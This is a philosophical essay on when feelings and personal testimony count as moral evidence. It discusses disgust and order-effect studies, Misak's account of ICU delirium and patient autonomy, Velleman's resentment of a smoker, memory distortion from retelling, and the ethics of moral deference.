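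Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite a conflicting belief, as when a man still feels afraid though he believes he is safe. In that case, he is right to keep the belief. Recalcitrant emotions are easily confused with recalcitrant experiences, which are supposed to correct the beliefs they conflict with. Someone in the middle of such a conflict may not be able to tell which of the two he is having.

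Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a good example, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made famous in a 1974 article. Huck believes that by helping Jim escape from slavery he is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn him in. When he gets the chance, his sympathy for Jim stops him. He concludes that he is too weak to do the right thing, not that his belief was mistaken. So he treats his sympathy much as the man in the cage treats his fear.

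Huck is wrong to do this because of what his feeling and his belief are based on, not because his feeling is stronger than the other man's. The man in the cage has evidence of his safety, such as the thickness of the bars, that does not depend on anybody's feelings, and his fear does not respond to it. Huck's belief rests only on the word of the adults who brought him up, whereas his sympathy comes from what he has learned about Jim while travelling with him. The persistence of a feeling against a belief shows that the two are independent, but to decide which should give way, we have to compare what each is a response to.

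### Brady's objection

Michael Brady, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), argues that the perceptual theory gives emotions the wrong role. Suppose a woman hears a noise downstairs at night and feels afraid. If her husband asks why she thinks they are in danger, "because I'm afraid" is a poor answer, whereas "because I can see it" is a good reason for thinking that there is a chair in the room. Brady concludes that her fear is not itself a reason to believe they are in danger, but that it keeps her attention on the noise and makes her look for reasons, such as a broken window. Once she has found a broken window, or found that the cat made the noise, her fear adds no further evidence.

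Once we have identified what a feeling is a response to, the feeling itself seems to add no further reason. In his essay "A Hanging" (1931), Orwell describes seeing the condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle on his way to the gallows, which made him realise what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Someone who opposes hanging because it destroys a healthy, conscious man should not count Orwell's horror as a second reason, because the horror was a response to that same fact.

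But Brady's conclusion is too strong while the search is still going on. A smoke alarm also makes people look for a fire, but it is still evidence of one. If the woman never finds out what made the noise, her fear may still be some evidence of danger, depending on how often she is afraid for no reason. Similarly, Misak says that moral feelings such as resentment or approval may be evidence that a thing deserves them, but that this evidence is defeasible and only begins a long conversation. David Velleman's resentment of a cheerful smoker, for example, led him to write an article about the right to die.

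### Does a bad smell make people judge more harshly?

If moral feelings are like alarms, we need to know how often they are false alarms. Psychologists have studied this by inducing incidental disgust, which is disgust unrelated to what people are judging. In a 2005 experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. Some then read the word in a story about Dan, a student representative who chooses discussion topics that will interest everyone. A few said that Dan was doing something wrong, though they could not say what.

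Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues reported four further experiments in 2008, with between 43 and 133 participants each. They released a foul smell, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to recall a disgusting event, or showed them a disgusting film clip. These participants condemned various acts more severely than others did, but in three of the experiments the effect appeared only in people who said they paid close attention to their bodily sensations. In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues found that people who had drunk something bitter also made harsher judgements.

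Later work has mostly gone against these findings. Landy and Goodwin, in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made moral judgements more severe by 0.11 standard deviations on average. This effect is so small that a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one only about 53 per cent of the time. After Landy and Goodwin corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01, which is practically zero.

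Schnall's group replied that an average hides the conditions under which disgust matters, such as when people attend to their bodies. This is a reasonable point, but David Johnson and colleagues (2016) did not find the effect in large samples, even among people who scored high on attention to the body. In 2020, researchers at several sites repeated the experiment with the bitter drink. Their 11 studies had 1,137 participants in total, compared with 57 in the original, and found no reliable effect.

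Landy and Goodwin's estimate is a better guide to what a stray feeling of disgust does than a recent meta-analysis that appears to support the hypothesis. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 on much the same scale. However, 49 of those studies are correlational, so they cannot show whether disgust causes severity. Salvo and colleagues also excluded unpublished studies, and their list does not include the multi-site replication or the study by Johnson and colleagues. The average was 0.30 for disgust as a passing state rather than a personality trait. Tasks involving cleanliness had no effect on average, and dirty surroundings had almost none. Results also varied so much between studies that the overall average is not very informative.

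A lasting tendency to feel disgust, by contrast, is linked to harsher moral judgements. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) analysed 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between being easily disgusted and judging acts to be immoral. Differences in disgust sensitivity would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. This is modest, but it gives a squeamish person a reason to trust his harsh judgements a little less.

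These results give some support to using feelings as evidence, because they suggest that people seldom mistake disgust at a bad smell for moral insight. They also weaken the view that feelings drive moral judgement, and Landy and Goodwin argue against strong versions of it. The most serious worry, however, is about disgust at the very thing being judged. A man who feels polluted by a low-caste person's touch is disgusted by the touch itself, and experiments with foul smells cannot show whether that disgust should be trusted.

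### Do philosophers' reactions depend on the order of the cases?

The order in which someone considers two acts should not affect how wrong either of them is. In a thought experiment philosophers often use, a runaway train will kill five people. In one version, Switch, a bystander can divert it on to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, Push, he can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. People usually think that pushing is worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order of such cases and found that order influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. This was a problem for the argument that experiments on untrained people don't show that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, an argument that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence.

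The same researchers then tested whether philosophers do better when encouraged to reflect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think about different versions of each case and made that half wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Participants rated each act from 1, extremely good, to 7, extremely bad. They rated diverting the train 3.2 on average when that case came first, but 4.2 when it followed a case in which the bystander pushed a man or dropped him through a trapdoor. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, much larger than any effect Landy and Goodwin found for disgust.

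Neither philosophical training nor reflection reduced the effect. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave the two acts the same rating if Switch came first, and 56 per cent did if it came second. The wording of a question also mattered. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman described two ways of responding to a disaster by how many people would die, 79 per cent of the philosophers preferred the riskier one, but only 32 per cent did when the same options were described by how many would be saved. In 2012 they had found that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, but the new study found no such effect on philosophers.

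Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann have since tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of these biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases. The expertise defence is therefore not quite hopeless, but it needs ethicists to have a much larger advantage than this.

It is less clear that order effects discredit feelings in particular. Push is the more upsetting case, but judgements about it changed least, from an average of 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Judgements about Switch, the less upsetting case, changed most. The psychologist Joshua Greene has suggested that the horror people feel at Push lingers and affects how they see Switch. If he is right, a feeling is still at fault, because people carry it over to a case that did not provoke it.

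In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) tested this explanation with cases that are not very upsetting. They asked 311 people whether someone should break one teacup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing the cup at a toy truck. The order of the cases still affected people's judgements. Diverting the train seemed less acceptable after the case of throwing, and throwing seemed more acceptable after the case of diverting. Horror carried over from the first case probably doesn't explain this, since few people would feel much horror about a teacup. Mihailov and colleagues prefer the explanation that the first case directs attention to a particular causal path, such as the one from the act to the death, which people then notice in the second. Their results are mixed. This theory did not predict that both judgements would move,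 and the order had no effect when they asked 333 other people whether breaking a cup violated a household rule.

Order effects therefore give us a reason to distrust fine comparisons between imaginary cases, whether or not anyone feels strongly about them. But they do not show that most such judgements are arbitrary. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, 24 per cent of all respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating in one order and 45 per cent in the other. The order must have changed the answers of at least a fifth of them, which is a lot, but the rest may have answered the same either way. A philosopher can partly guard against the effect by considering the cases separately, or by asking people who saw them in a different order.

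### Railton on what feelings learn

The philosopher Peter Railton gives the best case for trusting feelings. In "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), he argues that the brain systems behind emotion can learn and are not just crude, fixed reflexes. An animal looking for food forms expectations about what each place will yield, and revises them when it finds more or less than expected. Railton thinks that human feelings work in much the same way, and that a person's unease may reflect a great deal of past experience that she could not put into words.

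A well-known gambling experiment from 1997 illustrates the idea. Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. The players began to sweat slightly when they were about to reach for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later questioned players more carefully and found that they knew more early on than Bechara had thought. But Railton's argument requires only that feelings improve with experience, as the players' did, even if they don't come before knowledge.

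Railton applies this to a story that Haidt uses to argue that people invent reasons for moral verdicts they have already reached. A brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and neither is harmed. Most people say this was wrong but struggle to say why. Railton compares them to siblings who play Russian roulette for fun and are unhurt. They were still wrong to take the risk. Our unease about the first pair may similarly be a response to what such acts usually do to families. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people don't believe the part of the story that rules out harm.

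The strength of Railton's argument depends on what feedback people get. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to do so. Everyday life meets both conditions for some moral matters. A child who teases her friends finds out which remarks hurt, and adults find out whom they can rely on. In these cases people can discover that a feeling misled them.

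The man who feels polluted also learned a pattern, because his family regularly recoiled from certain people. His feelings predict their disapproval very accurately. But nothing in his childhood could have corrected the idea that the touch was unclean, because his relatives would have recoiled whether or not it was. Salvo and colleagues, citing Railton, think that people may learn to connect disgust with wrongdoing. The average link between disgust and moral severity was 0.43 in Western countries but only 0.06 in Eastern ones, which fits this suggestion, though there were just 16 Eastern studies. They also found no significant effect of disgust in the five studies on altruistic morality, which concerns the good of other people. So even if disgust is learned, it may not be a good guide to who is getting hurt. A feeling that evolved rather than being learned would need separate scrutiny.

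### What the prison officer could check

A feeling deserves most weight as evidence if it responds to the act itself, would change if the relevant facts changed, does not come from the belief it is supposed to test, and grew out of experience in which mistakes could be discovered. The prison officer, whose instructors taught him that pity for a condemned man is only bad nerves, can learn a good deal about whether his feelings meet these conditions without first deciding whether hanging is just.

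If a prison officer's pity at a hanging is just nervousness, he should feel much the same on other frightening duties, such as dealing with a riot, and feel it more when he is short of sleep. If he feels it only at executions, and more when the prisoner is terrified than when he is calm, it is a response to the prisoner. The officer can also ask how he came to feel it. He probably learned to pity people over many years of seeing them in distress and finding out whether he had understood them. His colleagues taught him to ignore his pity because they had to get through the day's work, and they would have taught him the same thing whether or not hanging was just. On this evidence, he should trust his pity more than his training.

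That does not make it decisive. His pity is a response to the prisoner's suffering, not to the fairness of the trial or to the murders that hanging might prevent. The murdered man's sister may feel anger that would pass all of these tests too, because it is a response to what the prisoner did. The officer should be less confident than he was that hanging is just, and should try to work out exactly what moved him. If it was the prisoner's terror during the last hour in his cell, he can describe that hour to his colleagues, and they can dispute whether it matters. They could hardly do that if he said only that he felt sorry for the man.

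## What can people's accounts of their own experience show?

If the prison officer describes the condemned man's last hour to his colleagues, they have to rely on his word for what happened and how it affected him. Most people learn about prison, war or serious illness from accounts like his. But many doctors now distrust such accounts as evidence. Advocates of evidence-based medicine, for example, want doctors to rely on randomised controlled trials rather than on intuition or single cases. Misak, whose main example is her own illness, argues that one person's story can still be evidence in ethics, as long as other people are free to question it.

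### A patient who passed the tests

In 1998 Misak spent almost a month in intensive care with a severe streptococcal infection and multiple organ failure. Doctors twice told her husband she would not live through the night. She also developed delirium, a state of acute confusion that often brings hallucinations and paranoia. In *ICU Delirium and Cognitive Impairment*, Misak describes reading the hospital's log of the time she tried to pull out her breathing tube. The staff gave her an anti-psychotic drug, which made her worse. She stopped when they told her she would die if she ripped out the tube.

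Even when she was in less danger, she still could not tell whether the nurses and doctors were trying to help her or kill her. But she persuaded them to take her off the ventilator, and then to let her leave intensive care, before they thought it wise. On the ward she wished she were back in intensive care, but after a couple of days she persuaded the staff to let her leave the ward too.

Misak's doctors were respecting the principle of patient autonomy. Under this principle, doctors should presume that a patient is competent unless they have evidence otherwise, and should let a competent patient take a full part in decisions even if she seems to be making a mistake. In "ICU Psychosis and Patient Autonomy" (2005), Misak argued that this presumption is shallow, because she had met the tests of competence while far from competent. She also cited medical research into delirium and the difficulty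 of testing patients who have a tube in their throat. She concluded that doctors should do what is best for such patients, even against their wishes. She expected many doctors and ethicists, and the patients themselves, to call this highly paternalistic.

The log supports her story because it confirms, independently of her memory, that she was psychotic. But it also records that she gave up a dangerous plan when someone told her what it would lead to, which suggests that she could still respond to a reason at one of her worst moments. She may therefore have been neither fully competent nor fully incompetent.

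### Velleman and the smoker

Velleman (1999) begins *A Right of Self-Termination?* with an after-dinner conversation he had while visiting another philosophy department. His hosts did not know that he was starting a year of chemotherapy. One of them waved a cigarette and defended his right to go on smoking and die of it, if he preferred that to quitting and merely surviving. Velleman was surprised at his own outrage. He said nothing, and ten years later he still regretted his silence.

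He thought at first that the smoker had forgotten his family, who would share the harm of his cancer. But this did not explain why Velleman felt insulted on his own behalf. He compares the feeling to hearing anti-Semitic remarks about somebody else from a speaker who does not know that he, too, is a Jew. He eventually found an argument that explained the insult:

1. What is good for a person is worth caring about only if that person is worth caring about.
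2. So the importance of a person's gains and losses depends on a value in the person, which Velleman, following Kant, calls dignity.
3. Gains and losses cannot outweigh the value on which their own importance depends.
4. The smoker claimed that the pleasure of smoking could make up for his early death, so he implicitly denied that he had this value.
5. He and Velleman did not differ in this respect, so he implied that Velleman did not have it either.

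To support the first step, Velleman points out that people who come to hate themselves often stop caring whether life treats them well. He concludes that it is wrong to end one's life merely because one is not getting enough out of it, though he takes no position on whether the law should allow assisted suicide.

The third step is open to doubt. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines someone whose pain is so bad that it fills his whole life. She thinks he could recognise the great value of being a person and still choose to die. Velleman replies that her argument treats dignity as a benefit weighed against others. But the man's pain matters because he matters, so concern for him could be a reason to let him die.

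A healthy reader can make this objection as well as a cancer patient can. Velleman's resentment led him to the argument but is not one of its premises, much as Brady would expect of an emotion. Misak thinks Velleman's case would still be weaker without his story. This seems right, because the story describes a reaction that the smoker's view of life does not explain. Anyone who thinks that only benefits and harms are at stake has to say what Velleman was responding to or argue that he was mistaken.

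### Reactive and evaluative reports

Misak divides accounts of experience into two types. A reactive report describes what something was like and how the narrator reacted to it. For example, Misak reports that she desperately wanted a say in her treatment, and Velleman reports that he resented the smoker. An evaluative report presents an experience that led the narrator to a moral judgement, and invites others to share the judgement. For example, Misak claims to have seen that it is dangerous to let gravely ill patients make decisions. The boundary is not sharp, because people's values affect even how they describe a pain.

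Reactive reports can overturn beliefs about what other people go through. The political theorist Iris Young observed that people in political disputes often assume they know what their opponents' lives are like, and that listening can correct them. She credits such listening with helping to reform the laws on rape and sexual harassment.

Hunt and Carnevale's *Moral experience* describes interviews that Carnevale and his colleagues held with families who had a child living at home on a ventilator, and with the clinicians who cared for these children. The families reported daily distress, but also enrichment, such as the child's enjoyment of ordinary pleasures and affection between brothers and sisters. Outsiders tend to see such a life as little but a burden. Like the divorced women in Stewart's research, these parents may want to believe that their sacrifices were worthwhile, so their accounts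 are not conclusive. But a doctor who thought it wrong to prolong these children's lives because they contained nothing good would need a different reason.

Misak's report on leaving intensive care has a similar use. She found the move to the ward hard and thinks hospitals should manage it better. Field, Prinjha and Rowan (2008), in *'One patient amongst many'*, interviewed 40 former intensive-care patients to learn why so many patients find this move stressful. If other patients describe the same difficulties, a hospital can try to fix them without first settling any dispute about autonomy.

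An evaluative report tests a moral principle more directly. The narrator describes the events that changed her mind so that readers can see for themselves why she judged as she did. She is not asking for moral deference, which would mean accepting her conclusion only because she holds it. If the story convinces readers that her doctors should have overruled her, their judgment conflicts with the principle of autonomy. They can then revise the principle, or look for a mistake in the story or in their response to it.

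In Misak's article the two types of report conflict. As a patient she wanted to make the decisions, but as the narrator she argues that she should not have been allowed to. Coming later does not in itself make a judgement right, since Orwell's judgement that his horror at the hanging was sentimental also came later, and he may have been wrong. Misak's later judgement has the advantage of explaining her earlier wish, because someone who suspects that her nurses want to kill her will naturally want control over what they do. But the recovered Misak also had less at stake than the patient. Years afterwards, she could say that she should have spent longer on the ventilator without having to endure it.

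### Why counting reactions is not enough

Suppose most people who had undergone a life-saving procedure said in a survey that they wished their doctors had let them die. Misak thinks this would only begin an ethical discussion. The survey would establish how patients react, but not whether doctors should act on those reactions. Velleman, for instance, argues that a wish to die does not settle whether one may die. The same limit would apply if most intensive care patients said they wanted a say, or if thousands of people rated an AI system's answers.

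Misak applies this to her own case. She says her argument would suffer if no other patient ever reported an experience that favoured paternalism. By Wiggins's standard, she would then have to explain why other patients in her position had not noticed what she did. Perhaps they had tried to forget the whole episode, or nobody had asked them. If no such explanation held up, she would have good reason to think she had misread her own experience. But the lack of such reports would not refute her argument, because the aim of moral inquiry is not to take a vote.

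She is right about the moral judgement, but her policy also rests on the factual claim that a good many patients pass tests of competence while deluded, and the number of cases matters much more to that claim. If she were the only such patient, she might be entirely right about her own treatment, but doctors would still have little reason to treat everyone else differently.

### What retelling does to memory

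Velleman wrote about the smoker ten years after they met, and Misak's article appeared seven years after her illness. Both were arguing for something, and the psychologist Barbara Tversky has found that arguing from a story can change what the storyteller remembers. In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, Tversky and Marsh (2000) gave 75 Stanford undergraduates a story about living with two new room-mates, each of whom did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral ones. The students studied it for five minutes. After a short break, a third wrote a letter recommending one room-mate to a fraternity or sorority, a third complained about one to the housing office, and the rest wrote down what they remembered about one. Twenty minutes later, they all tried to recall the whole story.

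Students who had written a slanted letter remembered, on average, 4.46 of a room-mate's nine acts that suited its purpose if the letter was about that room-mate, and 3.87 if it was not. They also tended to attribute the other room-mate's suitable acts to the one they had written about. Both effects narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the difference in recall was reliable only for letters of complaint. A second experiment, which used a recognition test and had usable results from 139 students, also found a slight tendency to attribute suitable acts to the wrong room-mate, but the students who had written slanted letters did not differ reliably from those who had written neutral accounts.

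The third experiment gave clearer results. Sixty-two students read about a murder with two suspects, and 37 of them then wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against one suspect. These students later recalled a larger share of the incriminating evidence against the man they had accused than against the other, and made more errors that counted against him. Students who had written neutral accounts showed no such bias, although their accounts had repeated about as much incriminating evidence, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Tversky and Marsh think that the purpose of a retelling gives people a schema, an organising idea such as "he did it", which later guides what they recall. In a final experiment, with 16 students, they found biased memory even after complaints that mentioned hardly any specific events.

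These experiments used a single retelling of an invented story, so the effect could be larger for an event that someone has described for years. It could also be smaller, since people may remember their own lives better than a page they studied for five minutes. For *Spinning the stories of our lives* (2004), Marsh and Tversky asked people to keep a record of how they told others about events in their own lives. The participants labelled 61 per cent of their retellings as distorted by exaggerations, omissions or similar changes, but only 42 per cent as inaccurate. According to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, people changed their accounts of 76 per cent of the events they described more than once, and they attributed the changes to having different audiences.

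Velleman's story contains a possible example. He quotes a phrase from a legal brief in favour of assisted suicide about the right to live and die by one's own convictions. He admits he cannot recall whether the smoker used those words, but when he read the brief, he seemed to hear the smoker's voice again. His uncertainty barely weakens his argument, which applies to anyone who holds the smoker's view.

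Misak's argument depends more on memory, because it requires that she was deluded while she passed for competent. Her testimony is also odd evidence, because the worse her delirium was, the better it supports her conclusion but the less we can trust her account of what went on around her. However, she mainly needs to remember what she believed, and a delirious patient may remember that quite well. Tenenbaum (2024), in *Competence or Experience*, recalls waking in intensive care to nightmarish hallucinations. He could not have said who or where he was, but he clearly remembers the beeping of the hospital, though even a clear memory may be wrong.

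Storytelling can also affect moral judgements even when the narrator has the facts right. McGregor and Holmes (1999), in *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, had people tell a story about a conflict between a couple. Two weeks later the story still influenced whom they blamed, even with any bias in their memories neutralised. Tversky and Marsh found nothing similar when they asked students to rate the two room-mates shortly after writing, so the effect may not be general. But it is a reason to be careful with evaluative reports in particular, because a narrator could persuade herself of a verdict by arguing for it, and checking her facts would not reveal this.

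### Questioning the narrator and the hearer

Misak cites Tversky's research herself but does not think it makes stories useless. Listeners already allow for exaggeration, and even four-year-olds do not believe everything they hear. Controlled trials also need scrutiny, since drug companies pay for many of them and researchers are under pressure to produce striking results. She proposes questioning stories as carefully as any other evidence.

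Some of her questions concern the narrator's record. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Faulkner, she notes that people trust a stranger's directions to the station more than his opinions about politics, and a man's report of the football scores more than his report of his own exploits. She might doubt a friend who exaggerates, particularly about her own children's talents, and believe another who never does. She also asks about motive: whether the narrator seems vain, bitter or more interested in telling a lively story than an accurate one, and whether ideology, nostalgia or self-hatred could explain what he says.

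She also asks whether the story is consistent, whether it fits the known facts, and whether it seems true to others who have been through something similar. The moral that the narrator draws should fit with other moral insights and survive the arguments against it. It should also be something a story could support. For example, if a woman claimed that childbirth had given her a conclusive argument about the relation between mind and body, we would doubt that any experience could provide one.

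Hearers have to examine themselves as well. They may find a story unconvincing because they are jealous of the narrator, because it offends their ideology, or because they are prejudiced against people like her.

Both Misak and Velleman meet these standards fairly well, partly because their reactions surprised them. But many of her questions help establish only whether a narrator is honest and accurate. A modest, truthful prison officer could describe a hanging exactly as it happened and still draw the wrong moral from it. To find out whether he had, his listeners would have to examine his reasons, relying partly on their own moral beliefs.

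Misak also says that recounting an experience has little value if it merely confirms what everyone thought. This is a mistake if hearers want to know how common an experience is. Someone who stayed clear-headed in intensive care, and was glad that her doctors listened to her, has nothing surprising to report and will probably not write an article. Readers who hear only surprising stories will then get a distorted picture, just as they do when journals publish only positive results.

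Misak explains why conflicting stories call for this questioning with a courtroom comparison borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Heath. If two witnesses contradict each other about what caused a traffic accident, the court assumes that one of them is mistaken, lying or misinterpreting what he saw, and tries to find out which. Misak thinks that we treat moral questions similarly, if less strictly. We would be puzzled by someone who said that nobody was to blame for an oil spill because everyone involved was blameless from his own perspective. Courts also still hear witnesses, even though psychologists have shown how unreliable they can be, because there is often no other way to find out what happened.

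The comparison with courtroom witnesses works better for reactive reports than for evaluative ones. Courts generally let an ordinary witness say what she saw, but not whether the defendant is guilty. An evaluative report both describes an experience and draws a moral conclusion from it. Misak's example shows why hearers should separate the two. A sadist may truthfully report that he got great pleasure from abusing someone, and conclude that the abuse was good. His hearers can believe him about the pleasure and reject his conclusion, for instance because he treated his victim merely as a means.

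### Can one story mislead a hospital?

A vivid story can persuade a hospital to adopt a policy that is bad for most of its patients. Misak's conclusion is open to this objection because she generalises from her own case to the critically ill. She says most of them have harrowing psychotic episodes. In 2015, Jorge Salluh and colleagues combined 42 studies and found delirium in 5,280 of 16,595 intensive-care patients, or about 32 per cent. The figure is much higher for people as ill as Misak was. Wesley Ely and colleagues reported in 2004 that 82 per cent of patients on ventilators became delirious, excluding those in a persistent coma.

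Her experience was therefore not a freak event, but she overstates how common it is in intensive care as a whole. If doctors there overruled every patient, they would take decisions away from many who never become delirious, though some of these would be too heavily sedated to decide anyway. Even patients who become delirious may be clear-headed for part of their stay.

Other research supports Misak's complaint that doctors can miss incompetence. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* reports that 52 of the patients recently admitted to a general medical ward, or about 27 per cent, lacked the capacity to consent. This was obvious in 38 of them, but the other 14 were identified only when a psychiatrist assessed them. Appel (2023), in *Decisional Capacity After Dark*, adds that doctors often assess a patient only once, so they may not discover that her choices are inconsistent.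 Misak asked to leave intensive care and then wished she were back, a change that a single assessment could easily have missed.

These findings suggest better testing of patients' capacity to decide at least as much as they suggest paternalism. According to *Admission to intensive care*, only a small proportion of critically ill older patients can make their own decisions, but doctors should try to identify those who can. They should also repeat the assessment, because capacity fluctuates and a patient may have it for one decision but not another. Doctors can make capacity more likely by treating a patient's pain, helping her sleep and dealing with poor hearing.

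The *Critical Care Cycling Study (CYCLIST) trial protocol* sets out a procedure of this kind for deciding who can agree to take part in a study. A patient in intensive care may consent for herself only if she is alert and calm, has shown no delirium for 24 hours, and her clinical team judges that she has the capacity to consent. Otherwise the researchers ask her family, and then ask her once she has recovered. The delirium test they use also works for patients who cannot speak. Its developers published it in 2001, three years after Misak's illness, so her doctors did not have it.

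Misak's story is good evidence against the belief that any patient who passes a test of competence is fit to decide, because a single counterexample can refute a universal claim. It cannot establish how many patients are like her, or that overruling them would leave them better off. Her doctors mostly gave way to her, so she can say little about how patients would experience a policy of overruling them. A patient who suspects that the staff want to kill her might become more frightened if they ignored everything she asked for.

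More stories would help only if they addressed the question. In the *Patient Testimonials* published by a group that studies delirium, a woman who survived more than 40 days of lung failure remembers only snapshots of that time. Her body recovered quickly once she was home, while "inside I was in meltdown". Her account confirms how much such patients suffer, but it doesn't show that their doctors should have made more of the decisions.

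### Experiences that words may not convey

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences teach people what something is like in a way that no description could, and some also change what they care about. Having a first child often does both. In her more fanciful example, all your friends have become vampires and tell you that it is wonderful, but that no human being could understand why. You have learned that they enjoy it, but not what it would be like. Paul thinks this prevents you from comparing it with your present life in the way a rational choice seems to require.

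Paul is mainly concerned with choices about one's own life, but her argument also raises a problem for Misak's use of stories. If only people who have been delirious can know what delirium is like, Misak's readers may not be able to learn what they need to know from her. Misak accepts that a reader cannot feel what she felt. She claims only that someone who pays close attention can partly understand it.

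This is enough for a large part of Misak's argument. Readers can see that a test of competence failed if they know that she passed it while she suspected the nurses of trying to kill her, even if they do not know how the suspicion felt. They can likewise follow Velleman's argument about dignity without having had cancer.

Paul's point matters more when readers have to decide how bad something is. A hospital committee might have to choose between keeping delirious patients on ventilators against their will and letting them come off too early. If none of its members has been through either, they may badly misjudge how much each would matter to a patient. They could ask people who have experienced both to compare them. Comparisons can help even someone who has never been in a hospital bed. Misak called intensive care an oasis after she had seen the ward, and an outsider can learn something about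 the ward from that.

Even these comparisons may mislead if an experience has changed the person who makes them. A contented vampire judges its life by the preferences it has as a vampire. Similarly, parents who have spent years looking after a child on a ventilator may have come to value things they once cared little about. Their report is still good evidence that such a life can be rewarding for those who live it. But it is less useful to a couple facing the decision for the first time, who cannot be sure they would change in the same way, or that they should want to.

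Paul may be right that parts of an experience are impossible to communicate. Misak can agree, as long as narrators do not use those parts as evidence in an argument. If a former patient says that only people who have been delirious can see why doctors should overrule the delirious, nobody else can tell whether she has noticed something important or is mistaken. She would do better to describe what she asked her doctors for and what she believed at the time, because the doctors can compare her account with what they saw.

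## Should anyone accept a moral conclusion on another person's word?

If a former patient says that doctors should overrule delirious patients but doesn't describe anything that happened to her, her listeners can agree only by deferring to her. Moral deference seems odd to many people, although they rely on others for most of what they know. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station usually follows the directions without questioning them. But if the stranger added that eating meat is wrong, and the traveller immediately gave it up, we would be puzzled.

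Perhaps he had no reason to think the stranger knew much about ethics. But the oddity seems to remain when the speaker is trustworthy. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, made one such example well known in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she talks to a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". Nobody objects if Eleanor takes her friend's word that animals can suffer, but many philosophers think she should make up her own mind about whether eating them is wrong.

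### Explaining the oddity

Hills argues that if the friend had no moral knowledge to pass on, as a sceptic might say, Eleanor should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who find her deference odd want her to make one for herself. Some moral knowledge may be a skill, like riding a bicycle, which nobody learns just by being told what to do. Being kind without being patronising, for example, takes practice. But one person can tell another that people should be kind. Elizabeth Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, also argues that testimony can give us moral knowledge, even if something about deference is problematic. The trouble can't be that moral claims are normative either, because, as *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out, deferring to others about etiquette or logic seems perfectly appropriate.

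Hills thinks that Eleanor gains knowledge but not moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why it is wrong to eat pigs can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion, and she can do the same in similar cases, such as eating oysters. These abilities come mostly from practice. They help a person judge new cases correctly, and Hills thinks they are also necessary for morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because honesty is good for business. Hills imagines a shopkeeper who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He means well, but he is not responding to what makes it right, such as the money belonging to the customer.

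This describes what Eleanor lacks well, but it does not show that she should ignore her friend. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. Eleanor can believe her friend first and work out the reasons later. By 2013 Hills had concluded that deference is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She compares it with drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who knows that he can't stop at one should not try to do the same.

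In 2007 Robert Hopkins proposed a stricter explanation, that testimony can make moral knowledge available but a further norm forbids us to use it unless we grasp the moral reasons for ourselves. Eleanor would be like a juror who has learned of a confession that the judge ruled inadmissible. This explains how it could be improper for her to rely on her friend even if her friend is right. But courts exclude evidence to keep trials fair, and it is less clear whom Hopkins's norm protects. If Eleanor were about to wrong someone and a reliable friend warned her, the norm would forbid her to rely on the warning until she saw the reasons for it. Hopkins could say that the norm can be overridden when enough is at stake. But then it is one consideration among several, and Eleanor may sometimes be right to defer.

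Sarah McGrath argues that the oddity is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts and some are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better than others at discovering them. Deferring to those people should then seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Non-cognitivists appear better able to explain the oddity, since an attitude is not information that one person can pass to another. But Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, doubts that they are. Sophisticated non-cognitivists want to make sense of moral disagreement, and one of them, Allan Gibbard, holds that if another person finds a norm credible, that can count in favour of accepting it.

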